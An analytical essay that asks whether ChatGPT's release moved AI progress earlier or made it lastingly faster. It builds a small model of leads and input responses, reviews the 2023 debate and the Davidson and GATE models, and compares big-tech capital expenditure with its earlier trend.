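# How an early AI advance can speed up the field by drawing in money and talent, and how to estimate it from the ChatGPT surge

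## Moving a field's path earlier versus making it faster

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language, on 30 November 2022. It reached a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December and probably 100 million monthly users by the end of January. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that UBS worked from web-traffic data, which showed about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

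Some of these estimates are less certain than the headlines suggested. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) could trace the million-user figure only to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in promoting the product. Korzekwa still judged the growth an outlier, though probably not a record, because the mobile game Pokémon GO grew faster.

Investment in AI grew after ChatGPT attracted users. Two years after the release, Semafor's *Two years ago, ChatGPT triggered an AI boom* credited the chatbot with setting off a wave of investment in companies that help build such tools. It also reported that AI companies made up 35% of the start-ups that venture capital had funded so far that year.

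ChatGPT could have accelerated AI in either of two ways. It may have moved the whole development of AI earlier by a fixed number of weeks or months, after which progress continued at the speed it would have had anyway. Or it may have raised the speed itself. The difference matters a great deal for estimating how much earlier a future AI system will arrive.

Both claims compare the actual world with an imagined one in which OpenAI held ChatGPT back. The *counterfactual path* is how spending, staffing and capability would have developed in that imagined world. The *lead* on a given date is the number of months by which the actual field is ahead of that path. If AI systems in June 2024 could do what they otherwise could not have done until December 2024, the lead was then six months.

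A *shift* is a change that leaves the lead constant: the field is six months ahead now and will be six months ahead in five years. A *lasting speedup* makes the lead grow for as long as anyone cares to follow it. There are two intermediate cases. In a *temporary speedup* the lead grows for a while and then stops growing, and in the remaining case it shrinks, because the counterfactual path catches up. Take a field that an advance has put six months ahead, with invented figures for its pace afterwards:

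| Effect | Pace afterwards, compared with the counterfactual path | Lead now | Lead in 5 years | Lead in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | the same | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Temporary speedup | 10% faster for two years, then the same | 6 months | 8.4 months | 8.4 months |
| Lasting speedup | 10% faster throughout | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Shrinking lead | 5% slower throughout | 6 months | 3 months | none |

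If a field moves 10% faster, it covers in ten months what would otherwise have taken eleven. A temporary speedup and a lasting one are identical over the first two years, so nobody can tell them apart from the early data alone. After a temporary speedup ends, the field keeps a fixed lead, just as it would if its path had shifted earlier.

Measuring the lead in months rather than in points on a capability scale avoids the common mistake of reading a widening gap in points as a growing lead. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every year and an advance has put the field permanently six months ahead. Its score is then always about 1.41 times the counterfactual score. When the counterfactual score is 100, the gap is 41 points; four years later, when the counterfactual score is 1,600, the gap is 663 points. Yet every milestone still arrives exactly six months early. For the same reason, a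 rise in yearly gains after ChatGPT would be little evidence that it made the field's progress faster. On a path that steepens anyway, yearly gains rise whether ChatGPT only moved the path earlier or had no effect at all.

The distinction predates the argument about ChatGPT and isn't specific to AI. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's whole future as a curve of value over time. An *advancement* shifts the rest of the curve to the left by a fixed amount, so that humanity reaches each point on it, say, a year sooner. A *speed-up* compresses the curve, so the time gained keeps growing. With a 1% speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Ord presents these as idealised shapes and expects real interventions to be messier. He also points out that the curve can't jump left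 overnight, and presumes that an advancement would build up over roughly the length of time gained. A shift in AI would presumably build up in the same way, over months of extra hiring and spending.

### How a visible advance feeds back into the field

An AI system can speed up the development of later AI systems without doing any research itself. When people see what it can do, they expect more from the field and invest more money in it. That money pays for more researchers and computing power, and these inputs lead to further progress, which gives people something new to see.

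The word "visible" matters at the start of the chain because much of the ability behind ChatGPT already existed in OpenAI's earlier language models, which developers could use through a programming interface. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Shortly after the release, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and the comments below it, he gave three main reasons for ChatGPT's success: OpenAI had trained the model to converse directly with users, anybody could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Others in the comments disagreed and found ChatGPT plainly better at dialogue than its predecessor. But if Christiano is even roughly right, visible capability can jump in a week when actual capability hardly changes.

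Economists at the San Francisco Fed, a regional bank of the US central banking system, counted the sentences about AI in companies' quarterly earnings calls and found a more than fivefold increase after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledge that talk may not lead to spending, and went on to ask whether investment followed. Venture capital did move quickly. *It's been a tough year to raise VC—unless you're an AI startup* (Dowd, 2023) reports that, among companies using the share-registry firm Carta, AI companies' share of Series A funding, usually a start-up's first large round, rose from 10% in the last quarter of 2022 to 27% in the first quarter of 2023. Part of that rise came from funding for all other companies falling by more than half.

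After that the chain slows down, because companies need time to hire researchers and to get chips and data centres. When these are scarce, some of the new money only raises salaries and prices. More researchers and chips then speed up progress, though seldom in proportion. People outside the laboratory react only once someone publishes or releases the result. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* notes that researchers who publish also gain money and prestige, which help them do more research.

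Even shifting the path earlier, without making it faster, depends on this chain. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a field six months ahead. To keep that lead, the field needs its researchers and computing power to keep arriving six months earlier than they otherwise would have. If these resources grow in response to visible capability, they do arrive early, and the field follows the same path half a year sooner. If they grow on a calendar schedule, because budgets are set once a year and chip factories take years to build, the field reaches each stage with fewer resources than it would otherwise have had there, so progress slows and the lead shrinks.

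A lasting speedup requires companies and investors to keep putting in more than they would have at the same level of capability on the counterfactual path. A boom in spending does not by itself meet this condition.

### Why a surge after a release does not prove a speedup

Comparing spending before and after ChatGPT's release may overstate its effect, because another release might have set off the same surge a little later.

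For example, suppose the field spends 2 units of money a month until a striking chatbot appears in December, when spending jumps to 3 units a month and stays there. A before-and-after comparison would attribute one extra unit a month to the chatbot, or 60 units over five years. But if a rival's chatbot would otherwise have caused the same jump in April, the December chatbot added one unit a month for only four months. That is 4 units in total, a fifteenth of the first estimate.

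If the higher spending makes the field 10% faster, the first answer implies that the field is six months ahead after five years and that its lead is still growing. The second implies that the speedup lasts only four months and gains the field a total of 0.4 months, or about twelve days. Observed spending is the same in both cases, so the answers differ only in the counterfactual path, which nobody observes.

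Ord argues that if a speed-up in history was bound to happen eventually, whoever causes it has only brought it forward, which makes it an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, since farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have changed the speed of what came later. Scholars disagree about which case the industrial revolution fits.

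The same question applies to ChatGPT on a scale of months, and the comments under Christiano's post contain an early argument about it. Oliver Habryka argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that the resulting investment added to what the field would otherwise have received. Christiano replied that the chatbot had such an impact because people's beliefs about language models lagged so far behind the facts. He thought that gap would have closed sooner or later, probably with the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, in March 2023. He proposed asking instead how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and by how much.

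Habryka did not accept that somebody else would soon have done the same. He argued that Anthropic was the only other laboratory that had built its own system for RLHF, and much of its staff came from OpenAI. He later pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved erratically. He thought Microsoft had trained it with the next best method, and he took its failure as a sign that ChatGPT was hard to replace. This evidence is weak because it rests on outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft trained the system, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job with a method that can give much better results. Christiano's argument also calls for some care, because he was defending his own earlier work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI.

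The two views were closer than they sound. A surge needs a trigger, but it doesn't have to be an equally good chatbot from a rival company. GPT-4 would have been enough if investors had found it just as impressive without ChatGPT before it. I find it hard to see which other company could have taken OpenAI's place within a few months, but Christiano's argument doesn't require one.

New competitors could have an effect that outlasts any change in timing. Habryka worried that ChatGPT had brought more of them into the field, including very large companies, and Christiano guessed that new entrants might matter more than the timing. A company that has built a research division does not usually close it when the excitement fades. By the same test, though, these entrants count towards a lasting speedup only if the next impressive release would not have drawn them in.

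### Overhang

So far we have assumed that the imagined rival release causes the same surge as the real one. It might well cause a steeper one because of an *overhang*, which is capability or spending that is possible but that nobody uses yet. With an overhang, a later start leads to faster catching up.

Christiano's post applies the idea to RLHF. He argues that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer. Progress would have been slower until they realised their mistake, then faster and more abrupt. Similarly, he expects that holding back the growth of spending would make it grow faster later, from a lower starting point. He would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room for a sudden jump. He judges that such effects cancel most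 of the benefit of slowing AI down in this way, but gives no calculation.

According to this argument, if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers and their rivals would have kept improving their models while the public kept underrating them, widening the gap between what people believed and what the models could do. A later release would then have surprised people more than ChatGPT did, and companies with plenty of cash and small AI budgets could have raised those budgets quickly. The counterfactual path would therefore start climbing later but climb more steeply, shrinking the lead ChatGPT gave the field.

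How far it shrinks depends on the kind of overhang. Beliefs can catch up within weeks, as the first two months of ChatGPT showed, and a rich company can approve a larger budget almost as fast. Training a researcher or building a chip factory takes years, so a field that starts late cannot easily recover the time. A capability can also go unused for a long time because nobody thinks to look for it, which is roughly what Habryka believed about RLHF and commercial chatbots.

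## A model of the feedback from a visible advance to spending and back

Whether a lead lasts depends on whether money, researchers and computing power arrive early along with the capability. A small model can show how much of them has to arrive, and how soon. The model simplifies by combining all inputs into one quantity, I, and all AI capabilities into another, c, and by leaving out differences between companies.

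We measure capability in months along the counterfactual path, where the early advance never happened. A capability of c = 24 is what the field would have been able to do 24 months after the starting date on that path. The field there gains one month of capability every month, so its pace is 1 by definition. Its inputs on that path start at 1 and grow at a rate g per month, reaching e^(gt) after t months. If inputs grow fourfold a year, g is about 0.116.

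The growing inputs don't push the counterfactual pace above 1, because each later month of progress takes more input to cover. After two years of fourfold growth the field has 16 times its original inputs and needs all of them to keep moving at the same pace. The main reason is that problems get harder once researchers have solved the easy ones. What matters, then, is the inputs the field has, I, compared with the inputs that its present stage calls for, e^(gc):

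pace = (I · e^(−gc))^β

The exponent β is the elasticity of progress with respect to inputs. With β = 0.5, a field with twice the inputs at the same stage moves only 1.41 times as fast, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results.

Larger economic models use equations of the same form. One is *GATE* (2025), which the research institute Epoch AI built to simulate how AI automation could affect the world economy. In it, the growth rate of hardware efficiency H is θ · H^(−φ) · R^λ, where R is research spending and θ is a constant. A positive φ means that improvements get harder to find as hardware gets better. If H would otherwise have improved steadily, we can measure it in months along that steady path, and the equation becomes the one above with λ in place of β.

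Now put the field x months ahead, so that c = t + x. Give it a proportion n more inputs than it would have had on the same date, so that I = (1 + n) · e^(gt). The calendar growth cancels out and leaves

pace = ((1 + n) · e^(−gx))^β

The lead grows by however much the pace exceeds 1. When n and gx are small, this comes to

dx/dt ≈ β(n − gx)

where dx/dt is the change in the lead per month. The input response n pushes the lead up. The term gx pulls it down, because a field that is x months early meets its problems before the inputs for them would normally have arrived. If n is larger than gx the lead grows, and if it is smaller the lead shrinks.

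AI spending grows so fast that gx is too large for the simple equation to be accurate. A field that quadruples its inputs every year doubles them in six months, so to keep a six-month lead it needs 100% more inputs than it would otherwise have had. The simple equation gives 69%. For large responses, ln(1 + n) has to replace n, and the responses below are multiples of gx on that logarithmic scale.

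### What different responses do to a lead

In this example, a field has a six-month lead, its inputs would have grown fourfold a year, and β is 0.5, an illustrative round number.

| Input response | Extra inputs at a six-month lead | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Half of gx | 41% | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
| Equal to gx | 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
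| 1.5 times gx | 183% | 8.8 months | 13.3 months |

If the advance draws in no extra spending, the field works on its problems with half the inputs it would otherwise have had. Its pace drops to about 0.71 times normal, and the counterfactual path catches up. Under the simple equation, the lead halves every 12 months, and the exact equation used for the table gives nearly the same result. After five years, about a week of the lead remains.

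If inputs fully track capability, the result is a pure shift, in which the field keeps the lead the advance gave it but doesn't extend it. In this case, just keeping that lead requires investors and companies to double their spending relative to what it would have been, and keep it doubled.

A response of 1.5 times gx makes the lead grow. In 24 months, the lead doubles under the simple equation and slightly more than doubles under the exact one. If the same response continued, the exact equation would make the lead infinite after a little over five years. That is impossible, so any such response has to weaken at some point, for instance because companies run out of money to raise or chips to buy.

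In the second row, half of the growth in inputs follows visible capability and half follows the calendar. The responsive share, s, is the fraction that follows visible capability. The lead shrinks at the rate βg(1 − s), so with the figures above it halves every 12/(1 − s) months. That is two years when s is 0.5 and ten years when s is 0.9.

The value of β affects how fast a lead grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens. An early advance can still matter when β is low, because a shortage of inputs then slows the field less and an existing lead lasts longer. With β = 0.25 and no response, the six-month lead would take 24 months to halve.

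The growth rate g also has a large effect, because a lead shrinks faster when spending is growing faster. If inputs would have grown only 20% a year, a field six months ahead would be short of inputs by less than a tenth, and its lead would take more than seven years to halve even without a spending response.

### A higher level of spending and faster growth of spending

An advance can also raise spending without putting the field ahead at first. Suppose it permanently adds 10% to inputs. The field moves about 5% faster in the first months, but the gain fades as the field gets ahead and reaches harder problems. The lead x stops growing when gx equals 0.10, so it never exceeds 0.10/g. If inputs grow fourfold a year, that limit is about 0.87 months, or 0.83 months using ln(1.10) instead of 0.10.

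A permanent 10% increase in inputs can't put the field more than 25 days ahead, because on the counterfactual path the field would have reached that level of inputs about 25 days later anyway. β doesn't appear in this limit and only governs how quickly the field approaches it. By the same reasoning, permanently doubling the inputs puts the field at most six months ahead, and multiplying them by ten puts it at most 20 months ahead.

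If the growth rate of inputs rises from g to g′, the pace of progress instead settles at g′/g and stays there as long as the faster growth does. This is because the pace settles where difficulty rises as fast as inputs, and difficulty rises by g for every month of capability gained. If inputs grow fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the field eventually moves 16% faster.

After one year of fivefold growth, spending is 25% above the counterfactual level, just as it would be after a one-off rise of 25%. But the one-off rise can never put the field more than 1.9 months ahead, while five years of fivefold growth put it about seven months ahead, with the lead still widening by nearly two months a year. In the long run, the growth rate of research inputs sets the rate of progress, and a higher level of inputs moves the field ahead without changing that rate. Economists call growth models with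 this property semi-endogenous.

The limit of 0.10/g depends on the assumption that spending would have kept growing quickly without the advance. If it would have grown 20% a year (g = 0.20), a permanent extra 10% moves the field ahead by about six months. If it would not have grown at all, g is zero, nothing cancels the effect of the extra inputs, and the field moves 5% faster permanently.

### Delays, new entrants and AI that does research

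Hiring and building take time, so suppose that inputs fully track capability, but only the capability that people saw d months ago. The lead shrinks while the field waits for its extra inputs and then levels off. Working through the simple equation gives a final lead of

x₀ / (1 + βgd)

where x₀ is the lead at the start. With the same growth rate and β as before, a delay of six months leaves 4.5 months of a six-month lead, and a delay of a year leaves 3.5. So a late response loses part of the shift for good, but not all of it.

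Some companies stay out of the field until AI passes some threshold and then found a research division, rather than responding in proportion to each advance. Suppose these companies add 10% to the field's inputs and would otherwise have entered four months later. Their early entry puts the field about five days ahead, and without any further response that lead halves every year. If they would otherwise never have entered, they raise the level of inputs permanently, and the lead approaches 25 days.

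Even in that case, new entrants produce a lasting speedup only if they make inputs grow faster, for example because rivalry leads every company to raise its budget by a larger percentage each year than it otherwise would have. Such a race is plausible, but to show it, an outsider would need evidence of budget growth over several years, not just a count of new companies.

AI systems that do AI research also provide an input that depends directly on capability, without investors having to notice an advance. As AI takes over more of the research, the responsive share rises and a lead becomes more durable. In the extreme case where the pace depended only on capability, a field six months ahead would stay exactly six months ahead, however explosive its progress became, so an explosion that would have started in June would start the previous December.

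Even a loop this powerful only shifts progress earlier, because the counterfactual path has the same loop. The lead would grow if, for instance, the speed of an advance impressed investors so much that they spent more than they would have if the same systems had come later.

### The 2023 debate about compounding

People who worry about the risks of AI argued over this in February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release. The AI safety company Conjecture started the debate with its post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which disputed two arguments from Christiano's essay on RLHF: that doing work others would soon have done matters little, and that using up an overhang early makes later progress less abrupt.

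Conjecture replied that even a small step taken slightly early can have large effects later. Progress often follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential for a long time, and a small increase near the start of an exponential grows into a large one. A graph of two such curves had a line marking the first "lethal" AI, which the higher curve reached years before the lower one.

A commenter who had worked on DeepMind's alignment team objected that the "small" increase in the graph was actually a third or a half of all the remaining progress before catastrophe, which the rest of the field would have needed years to make. The same commenter wrote that exponentials are "memoryless": if you move an exponential to where it would have been in a year, each later milestone comes exactly one year earlier. So you don't need to think about compounding, only to estimate how long everybody else would have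 taken to make the same progress.

An OpenAI employee in the thread agreed in part, and separated two claims that the post had conflated. Small early improvements lead to bigger differences in capability later, but they don't shorten the time to a given milestone by more than the original gain, at least on an exponential path. The second point holds on any path where the pace of progress depends only on the capability the field has reached, because a lead on such a path stays constant in months. That includes hyperbolic paths, where the growth rate keeps rising, although the commenter thought they might be an exception.

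One of the post's authors defended the graph as an illustration and gave an example in dollars: a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment now, growing at 20% a year, leads to far more than $2 billion extra after ten years. That is true, and the extra would be about $12 billion. But if the field would otherwise have invested $20 billion, growing at the same rate, the extra is 10% of that baseline both today and in ten years. Investment stays about six months ahead of where it would have been.

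The "memoryless" reply assumes that researchers, chips and money all come early too, because its equation makes progress depend only on capability and has no separate term for inputs. In the small model, this is the case where the responsive share is 1. The OpenAI employee described the opposite extreme, in which a button makes years of research happen instantly, the field pauses for the same number of years, and it then resumes its old course with the whole lead gone. The commenter argued that relying on this case requires confidence that nobody will be impressed enough by the demonstrations to spend more in the meantime.

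Christiano's position was between the two. In a comment, he called it "a very plausible view" that making AI look one year better now brings overall timelines forward by half a year. The gain is less than a full year because progress also depends on investors gradually scaling up, computing getting cheaper, people training for the field, and companies building products. These take time, and although they can speed up when AI looks better, they do so by less than a year. He gave no calculation. By the same reasoning, he guessed that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, the field might have reached early-2023 capabilities by 2018. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so a ten-year lead would have shrunk to about five.

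We can use the small model to see what Christiano's half year would require. With fourfold growth and β = 0.5, a lead halves over five years if the responsive share is 0.8, and over ten years if it is 0.9. In the simple equation, a full response that comes about 17 months late has much the same effect. So the estimate is compatible with investors responding strongly to what they see. It is also compatible with both a slow decline of the lead and a delay followed by a permanent shift, which have different consequences after the date Christiano had in mind.

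The two sides also disagreed about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out intermediate steps. Conjecture argued that a small circle had known of the method for years before laboratories used it, and that the gap had slowed progress a great deal. Christiano thought the method caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect. He added that any effect must have come through slower growth of investment. If so, the feedback through money was already the main way one early technique could matter, and the disagreement is about how much investors would have noticed.

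### How two larger models let investment respond

In a January 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, describes several feedback loops. Better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and so attracts investment in better AI. Automation also speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper. Davidson's report also includes a loop in which AI speeds up software research.

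Investors in Davidson's model respond mainly at what he calls "wake up", the moment when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Before then, inputs to hardware research grow by about 4% a year and inputs to software research by about 20%. Afterwards, hardware inputs grow by 17% a year and software inputs by 25%. The share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Spending on training also rises gradually as AI raises economic output.

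In the long version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that he based such numbers on how fast the chip maker TSMC had grown, how fast countries raised munitions production in the Second World War, and how fast American research budgets grew after the war. He calls the results "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Wake-up raises the growth of inputs, so it changes g to g′. Software research should eventually go 25/20, or 1.25, times as fast. For hardware, Davidson expects the computing power that a dollar buys to go from doubling about every three years to doubling about every nine months. This takes a long time because progress in his model depends on all the research done so far, and that total barely changes at first when yearly spending starts to grow faster. The lag for hardware is more than ten years. Davidson worries that he was too conservative in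 leaving out a one-time jump in spending, which would shorten the lag.

An early advance that brings wake-up forward by a year speeds up the field only temporarily, because wake-up would have happened anyway. Inputs to hardware research grow for one extra year at 17% instead of 4%, which leaves them permanently about 14% higher. Growth at 17% would produce that increase in nine months, so the lead in hardware can't exceed nine months. For software, the extra year leaves inputs about 5% higher, which gives a lead of less than two and a half months. These figures leave out the work done by AI itself, which multiplies human inputs in Davidson's model and would preserve more of the lead.

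An early wake-up is thus a partial shift, unless investors would otherwise never have woken up. The size of the shift depends on how much earlier the wake-up comes. Davidson mentions that scaling up training runs today might trigger wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years, and he weighs this against the overhang argument that Christiano made about early spending.

The single threshold is the least realistic part of the model. Davidson notes that the money could come from companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders drawn by impressive demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. Before the threshold, a better chatbot has almost no effect on investment, so a lead from an early advance would mostly shrink. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson guessed that wake-up would come around 2034. After the surge of 2023, the reviewer already thought this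 was far too late. The reviewer also regarded the single date as a convenience, and expected a gradual process that had begun and would intensify.

Davidson called it a significant weakness that he did not model companies' incentives to invest, and mentioned that Epoch was working on a model that would. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses how much of the world's output to invest in chips, research and other capital to maximize consumption over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how capable AI will become with any amount of computing power.

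Such a planner can't be surprised by a striking demonstration, so there is no rise in inputs like the one ChatGPT is supposed to have caused. A technical advance still changes the plan, because better algorithms make each chip more useful, but the stock of chips doesn't jump at the same time. GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. If a stock of 100 units takes about a year to double without serious trouble, adding 10 units in a year costs 10.5 and adding 100 costs 150. The planner therefore adds chips gradually, and part of the lead can be lost in the meantime, as in the case of the delayed response.

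In an optional extension of GATE, the planner is unsure how far automation can go. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who wrote about the model's results for Epoch, used a version in which there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them. Progress up to 30% is consistent with both possibilities, so the planner learns nothing from it. As soon as AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the pessimistic possibility and raises investment.

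This resembles wake-up, except that the jump follows from beliefs. But full automation is always the true outcome in GATE, so evidence can only make the planner more optimistic. A model for estimating how investors respond to news would also have to allow for disappointment. In another extension, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and therefore invest too little, but the planner makes one plan and keeps to it even when the returns turn out higher than expected.

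The bigger difficulty is that GATE's spending far exceeds actual spending. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion in the default simulation, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data-centre project. Assuming that companies capture little of the benefit barely changes the $25 trillion figure. Adding the planner's uncertainty lowers it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

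Potlogea and Ho don't claim to know why the gap is so large. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they list other possible reasons, including expected regulation, the cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to believe in anything so abnormal. They also allow that investors may see something that GATE leaves out. How much a visible advance affects spending depends on which explanation is right. ChatGPT could have drawn in a great deal of money by correcting investors who had simply underrated AI, but a popular chatbot would have removed few of the real obstacles that may have been holding them back.

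## Measuring the rise in AI spending after ChatGPT

Applying the model to ChatGPT requires knowing how fast the inputs to AI progress were growing before November 2022 and how far they have since risen above that trend. No published record measures these inputs directly. The usual substitutes are venture funding for AI start-ups, AI companies' own research budgets, and capital expenditure by the large cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet.

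| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out | What it includes besides AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding | Money that investors put into AI start-ups | AI work inside large companies | Start-ups that build products on other companies' models |
| Capital expenditure of cloud companies | Data centres, chips, power equipment and other long-lived assets | Salaries and rented computing power | Warehouses, and computing for search, video and AI products already on sale |
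| Research budgets of AI companies | Researchers' pay, and computing power for experiments and training | Research by chip makers and other suppliers | Little, if the accounts separate research from serving users |

Research budgets are the closest measure of the inputs in the model, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in the years after ChatGPT and did not have to publish accounts. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, report their research and development (R&D) spending only as a single total that also covers products such as office software and phones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from venture funding, which reacts fastest, and capital expenditure, which has the longest consistent record.

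### Venture funding in the first months

AI companies that use Carta raised $754 million in Series A rounds in the first quarter of 2023, 58% more than in the quarter before, according to Dowd. All other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, down 54%.

Most of the rise in AI's share from 10% to 27% came from a fall in funding for other companies. Based on the percentages, AI companies raised about $480 million in the last quarter of 2022 and other companies raised about $4.5 billion. If the others had raised $4.5 billion again, AI's $754 million would have been 14% of the total. So about five of the 17 percentage points came from AI companies raising more.

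The extra money for AI is harder to estimate. It was about $280 million if AI companies would otherwise have raised the same amount as before, or about $530 million if their funding would have fallen as steeply as other start-ups' did. Interest in AI may also have caused part of the fall elsewhere, because venture funds have limited money and could have moved some of it from other start-ups to AI.

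A dollar that moves from a delivery company to an AI laboratory is a new input to AI progress, even if total investment stays the same. But AI's share of investment cannot exceed 100%. Reallocation can therefore raise the level of AI funding for a while, but it cannot permanently raise the growth rate, which a lasting speedup would require.

Some of the money also went to companies that were already doing much the same work. Dowd describes AptEdge, a customer-service start-up that had used AI since its founding in 2019 and began to rely heavily on generative AI after ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive called generative AI "the last mile of our product" but said investors wanted to see it. The $11 million AptEdge raised in 2023 counts as AI funding, though little of it is likely to improve AI models.

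The Carta figures are also small. AI's Series A total for that quarter equals about a week of Microsoft's 2023 capital expenditure. The figures are useful as an early sign of what investors believed, but not as a measure of the field's inputs.

### Capital expenditure since 2015

Listed companies report capital expenditure every quarter, and Charles Fitzgerald has compiled the figures for the largest cloud companies on his blog, Platformonomics, for a decade. His totals include finance leases, through which companies get equipment, mostly servers, and pay for it over its useful life. The table combines his *Follow the CAPEX* (2021), the 2022 to 2025 editions, and the *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The figures for 2026 are company forecasts that Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX* at the end of October.

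| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 | 23.5 | 18 | – | – |
| 2020 | 54 | 22.3 | 20.6 | – | – |
| 2021 | 73.7 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 143 |
| 2022 | 67.5 | 31.5 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 159 |
| 2023 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 155 |
| 2024 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 251 |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 91.5 | 118 | 72.2 | 416 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

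All amounts are in billions of dollars. The figures for Amazon and Microsoft in 2019, and for Microsoft and Meta in 2021, are calculated from the growth rates in the following year's review. Platformonomics left Meta out of its totals until the review for 2024.

Finboard's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Cash flow* lists Alphabet's spending for earlier years as $9.9 billion in 2015, $10.2 billion in 2016, $13.2 billion in 2017 and $25.1 billion in 2018. The data graphics site Voronoi puts the four companies' combined spending at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020.

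In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the four companies' total capital expenditure was slightly lower than in 2022. Microsoft, which hosted ChatGPT in its data centres, raised its spending by 45%. Alphabet's rose by only 2%, and Amazon and Meta cut theirs. Amazon had built too much during the pandemic, when it doubled its warehouse network. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up its building noticeably, despite its experience and well-organised purchasing. New data centres need permits, grid connections and scarce parts. A comparison of 2022 with 2023 would therefore have found no effect on the total, even if the companies had already decided to spend more.

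Spending has accelerated since then. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* also counts Oracle and reports $230.4 billion for the latest quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

Oracle can't account for the whole difference between 84% and 118%, because PYMNTS's total for five companies a year earlier is lower than the $113 billion that the *Financial Times* counted for four, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. PYMNTS counts purchases of property and equipment in company filings, and its total is most likely lower because it leaves out finance leases, which made up about a quarter of Microsoft's spending in 2025. If companies shift from leasing to buying, purchases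 grow faster than total spending. The 84% is probably closer to the underlying growth.

The companies' headline capital expenditure figures aren't directly comparable because they use different definitions. Epoch AI points out that Microsoft includes new finance leases, Meta includes repayments on its leases, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. Epoch therefore used the companies' filings to add up cash purchases and new finance leases for each one.

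### Spending against its earlier trend

On a logarithmic scale, spending that grows by the same percentage every year is a straight line, so a change in growth shows up as a bend. If spending would have stayed on the old line without ChatGPT, the gap between actual spending and that line, in natural logarithms, is ln(1 + n) in the model. A gap of 0.10 means spending is about 10% above the line, and a gap of 0.69 means it is double.

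The result depends heavily on which years the trend line covers. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have consistently defined figures from 2019 onward, and the best-fitting line for 2019 to 2022 rises by 21% a year. Voronoi's totals for 2015 and 2020 imply 32% a year. The table compares the three companies' spending with both rates, starting the 32% line from their 2020 total of $97 billion.

| Year | Actual, in $ billions | Line at 21% a year | Distance in logarithms | Line at 32% a year | Distance in logarithms |
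|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 127 | 166 | −0.26 | 221 | −0.55 |
| 2024 | 212 | 200 | +0.06 | 291 | −0.32 |
| 2025 | 344 | 242 | +0.35 | 383 | −0.11 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 590 | 292 | +0.70 | 505 | +0.16 |

In 2026, the three companies are spending twice what the 21% trend line gives, but only 17% more than the 32% line. In 2025, their spending was still below the 32% line.

The steeper line is probably too steep. Voronoi's total for four companies in 2020 is lower than Platformonomics' total for three, so Voronoi must be leaving out leases. In 2018 and 2019, Amazon paid for about half its capital expenditure with debt such as leases, but in 2020 it paid cash for 75%. Counting only cash purchases therefore made growth up to 2020 look faster than it was.

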